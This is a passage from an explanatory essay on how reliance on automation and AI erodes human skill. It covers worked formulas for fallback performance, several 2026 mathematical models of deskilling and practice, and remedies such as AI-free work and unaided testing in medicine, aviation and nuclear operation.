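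Celestial navigation makes a good fallback because it can't be jammed, although cloud can hide the stars. It is accurate only to a mile or two, but that is enough in mid-ocean, where a navigator usually has time to repeat a measurement. Few skills are this easy to fall back on, since a cockpit crew or a Patriot operator has minutes or less to act.

Bringing the subject back also did not restore the skill at once. Officers who trained during the gap had missed it, and the new lessons were brief. An officer who took the lessons and then used GPS for ten years might be as out of practice as Casner's pilots were at navigating by radio beacon.

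Someone also has to recognise wrong advice. An attacker can feed a GPS receiver false signals that make it show a believable but wrong position without a fault warning. A navigator who can check the position another way has a chance of noticing. Skill alone is not enough, though. With the AI on, the British radiologists in the eye-tracking study missed cancers they could find without it.

Developers and hospitals also need experts to train and test AI systems. Microsoft could score MAI-DxO only because doctors had already worked out an accepted diagnosis for each case. This is a good reason to keep some experts but a weaker reason for every doctor to keep practising unaided. In some fields, a laboratory can supply the right answer instead. But experts usually start as trainees who do a lot of routine work, so a profession that hands all of that work to AI could eventually run short of people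 able to test the AI.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how much a weak fallback matters. Let *π* be the share of cases in which the machine works, *A* its success rate in those cases, and *s* the success rate of a person who takes over when it does not. Then:

expected success = *πA* + (1 − *π*)*s*

Suppose an operator working alone succeeds 90% of the time. A machine then takes over, works in 99% of cases and succeeds in 98% of those. Through lack of practice, the operator's unaided success falls to 70%. These numbers are invented, but they give the following results for 10,000 cases:

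| Situation | Failures while the machine works | Failures when it is out | All failures | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone, before automation | – | – | 1,000 | 90.0% |
| Machine, with the operator's skill kept at 90% | 198 | 10 | 208 | 97.9% |
| Machine, with the operator's skill down to 70% | 198 | 30 | 228 | 97.7% |

When the automation is unavailable, the failure rate rises from 10% to 30%, but the overall success rate rises from 90% to 97.7%. The lost skill adds 20 failures, fewer than the 772 that the automation prevents.

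Practising on real cases may not be worthwhile even to prevent those 20 failures. When the operator handles a case the machine could have handled, the chance of failure rises from 2% to 10%. Practising on 250 of the 10,000 cases would therefore cause about 20 extra failures and cancel the benefit. If the operator needs more practice than that to maintain a 90% success rate, the practice should be in a simulator or on old cases.

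The result depends heavily on how often the machine works. With *s* at 0.70, automation does worse than the original operator once *π* falls below (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.70), or about 0.71. A hospital would notice a machine that was out of action that often, but a navy might not find out until a war, when an enemy jammed a system that had worked nearly all the time in peace.

The formula also gives every failure equal weight and spreads failures evenly over time. If the 1% of lost time came as a single outage, all of a hospital's staff would fail at the higher rate for three or four consecutive days a year. The cases in which a machine stops working are probably also harder than average, so a person's ordinary success rate may be too high a value for *s*.

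A more serious omission is the errors that nobody notices. The formula treats *A* as fixed, but when a person checks the machine's work, *A* depends partly on that person:

*A* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c* − *mf*

Here *m* is how often the machine is right, *c* is the share of its mistakes that the checker corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the checker wrongly changes. If *m* is 0.96 and the checker corrects half the mistakes and never spoils a right answer, *A* is the 98% used above. If the checker loses skill and corrects only a quarter of the mistakes, *A* falls to 97% and there are 99 more failures in 10,000 cases. That is about five times the loss from weaker takeovers, because it affects the 99% of cases in which the machine seems to be working normally.

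But checking can also do harm. A person who corrects half the mistakes but overrules 2.1% of the right answers adds nothing, because the new errors cancel out the corrections. This is a realistic danger, since doctors using the AI in the GPT-4 trial scored far below the AI alone. A checker's skill is worth maintaining only if it helps them tell good advice from bad.

### Models with a tipping point

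In the calculation, unaided skill falls to 70% and stays there. In several mathematical models published in 2026, skill and reliance change together, and some predict a sudden collapse.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, make two assumptions. Skill grows when people do the work themselves and fades when they hand it over, and people hand over more whenever the AI does better than they do. If *s* and *A* now stand for the skill of the person and the AI on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of work handed over:

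rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

rate of change of *p* = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *A*)²]

Δ is how fast skill fades relative to how fast it is learned, and *κ* is how quickly people adjust their reliance on the AI. In the model's two stable outcomes, a person either becomes fully skilled and stops using the AI, or hands over everything and loses the skill completely. The outcome depends on their starting skill and starting reliance, so two similar trainees could finish at opposite extremes. Better AI makes complete loss of skill more likely, because people find it worth relying on at higher levels of skill.

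These extremes depend on people being free to adjust their reliance indefinitely. If an employer fixes the share of work handed over, *p*, the second equation no longer applies and the tipping point disappears. Skill then settles at (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*), which has the same form as Krakauer's formula for partial disuse. With 80% of the work handed over, that gives 0.71 if skill fades a tenth as fast as it grows, and 0.20 if it fades equally fast. A rule that people must do a fifth of their work unaided could preserve most of the skill or very little of it, depending on Δ, which nobody has measured for radiologists or pilots. Huang and Vishnoi say their model describes general patterns and is not a calibrated account of human behaviour.

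Krakauer's full model, which includes the tool's availability, also has two stable states. In the model, people who never learned the skill become dependent on the tool once its availability passes about 0.38 of its maximum, while well-trained people become dependent at about 0.87. Once the skill is lost, making the tool scarcer restores it only when availability falls far below the level at which it was lost. Krakauer also argues that tools differ in how much knowledge people keep without them. A map shows how places fit together, so people remember some of this when the map is gone, but satellite navigation doesn't show how the route was chosen.

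Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skill fades as strong, but the evidence for the two stable states in his model as only moderate and indirect. He proposes to test for these states by giving the same people more access to a tool and then less. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial did roughly this, and the doctors finished close to where they had started. They showed no sign of being stuck at a lower level of skill, although they may not have used the AI enough for that to happen.

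*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) goes furthest in fitting such a model to data. It also assumes that learning requires some existing skill, so recovery from near zero is extremely slow. In its simulations, people keep more than 80% of full skill when AI is less than 80% as capable as human experts. Average skill drops to 59% when AI reaches 85% of expert capability, and to 16% when it reaches 90%. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI leaves them with 92% more skill than in the baseline simulation.

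The model, which has three adjustable numbers, explains about 95% of the variation in 102 average mathematics scores from PISA, the international school tests, in 15 countries. But Park and colleagues used the spread of internet access as a proxy for how much work pupils handed to technology, and many other things affected schools between 2003 and 2022, including the pandemic. The fit also tests only the equation for learning and forgetting, not the predicted collapse at 0.85, which comes from the simulations.

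Park and colleagues' evidence from separate fields is even weaker. They set each field's rate of forgetting to match a single result, which they acknowledge cannot test the model. For colonoscopy, they assume that lost skill caused the whole fall in detection in Poland. For aviation, they treat 38% of pilots failing a task as a 38% loss of ability.

AI passed the threshold with GPT-4 in March 2023 by the paper's own measure, which averages scores on four exams and benchmarks. This does not refute the model, because a collapse could take years to appear. But the figure of 0.85 is not a sound basis for policy.

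### How much skill an organisation would pay to keep

Other models describe what a sensible employer would do, knowing that skill fades. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) consider an organisation whose staff and software both check work for errors. The staff's skill helps even while the software is running. But as the software improves, each hour of practice prevents fewer errors, so the organisation cuts back on practice.

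They illustrate this with three automated checkers that differ only in quality. In each case the organisation chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total cost, counting all the harm from missed errors:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
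| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of errors, so staff with the strong checker begin an outage not much better than beginners. They recover because the organisation starts retraining at once. Its choice is still reasonable, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. That supports the objection that some loss of skill is worth accepting.

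An organisation might still insist on a minimum level of unaided skill, especially if a few very bad days would be unacceptable. In the same example, guaranteeing that staff could always catch half the errors would add about 15% to the organisation's costs with the strong checker, but the total would still be about a third lower than with the medium one. Better automation can therefore save enough money to cover the cost of practice, but it also makes practice less attractive, so someone has to require it.

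Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people after a failure is not enough. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it needs.

All these figures come from invented settings. The checker in the example is unavailable a fifth of the time, which few employers would tolerate. If outages were rarer, a cost-minimising organisation would have even less reason to maintain skill. Gan and Gan cite the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation but acknowledge that it does not isolate the process in their model.

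Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, ask which workers a company would give practice to. They assume that the AI outperforms all the workers, so having any of them do the work lowers output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. If workers cannot change jobs, the company gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and would perform worst if the AI failed.

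The answer can reverse when workers are free to leave. Employers that cannot compete on pay then attract people by offering work that builds their skills, which matters most to workers who are already skilled. Beginners could get the least practice, raising the risk of never-skilling. Singh and colleagues derive this from a mathematical model that they do not fit to any company's data, so it is a warning about incentives, not a forecast.

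### Comparing the remedies

Practice matters in all the models, but they can't be used to determine how much a particular profession needs. Three practical remedies have different drawbacks, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

| Remedy | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled work without AI | Worse results on those cases if AI helps | Pilots with more recent practice fly better by hand, but no trial has tested a set amount of AI-free work |
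| Deciding before seeing the advice | Less time saved | Short experiments show less over-reliance, with no long-term test of skill |
| Regular unaided testing | Staff time and a supply of checked cases | It can detect a loss, but it preserves skill only if it leads to more practice |

Nuclear power stations already combine regular practice with tests. Under the US rules described by Gan and Gan, a reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also practise certain emergencies and take an operating test every year. These rules count hours rather than measuring how much practice each skill needs, so a hospital cannot simply copy the numbers.

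The harm from AI-free days depends on how much the AI helps. In the Veterans study, AI raised adenoma detection by 4.9 percentage points. If the agency did a tenth of its 240,000 colonoscopies a year without AI, doctors would find no adenoma in roughly 1,200 patients in whom they would have found one with AI. Many of these growths would probably be small, but missing them is still a real harm to weigh against an uncertain loss of skill. On cases as hard as Microsoft's, where AI may be right more than twice as often, working without it would be much harder to justify. Doctors could instead practise on old cases without harming patients.

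Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer usually sacrifices less than having them work without it, because the patient still gets the AI's help. Singh and colleagues cite Shell, which requires employees early in their careers to frame a problem before they use AI. Radiologists in the MASAI trial worked partly this way, and AI still reduced the number of readings by 44%. Deciding first is less useful when the AI is mainly meant to do the whole job faster.

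Writing down first impressions might also make people too stubborn. If the doctors in the GPT-4 trial ignored good suggestions because they were attached to their first impressions, this could make the problem worse. A trial should count how often people reject correct advice as well as how often they catch mistakes. Having the assistant give hints or feedback instead of full answers has better experimental support for students, but it is less suitable when a patient needs an answer today.

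Testing is the natural place to start because it shows whether there is a problem to pay for. Gan and Gan suggest giving people fresh cases, some with errors, and scoring them without the AI. To separate real skill from a habit of flagging everything, they use a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. Someone who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases scores 1.645. Someone who catches 90% with the same false alarm rate scores 2.93. A test with 100 flawed and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.25, so it can detect a large loss of skill but not a small one.

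For a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, such a test would add about 4% to the year's reading. The hospital could use old images whose outcomes it knows, and score the AI on the same set to check for an unnoticed drop in its accuracy. Everyone would know it was a test, which would avoid the problem Bainbridge saw in staging failures during real work.

Some organisations may be able to manage with less human skill. Gan and Gan point out that a second, independent checking system could cover an outage, or managers could postpone decisions until the first system is working again. Accepting more false alarms also helps. In their example, when the strong checker failed, staff who had relied on it caught 21.5% of errors if they could wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, and 50.6% if they could wrongly flag 20%. A screening clinic could accept more false alarms for a few days by calling back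 more women. The Patriot crews could not accept more, because each false alarm might have killed a friendly pilot.
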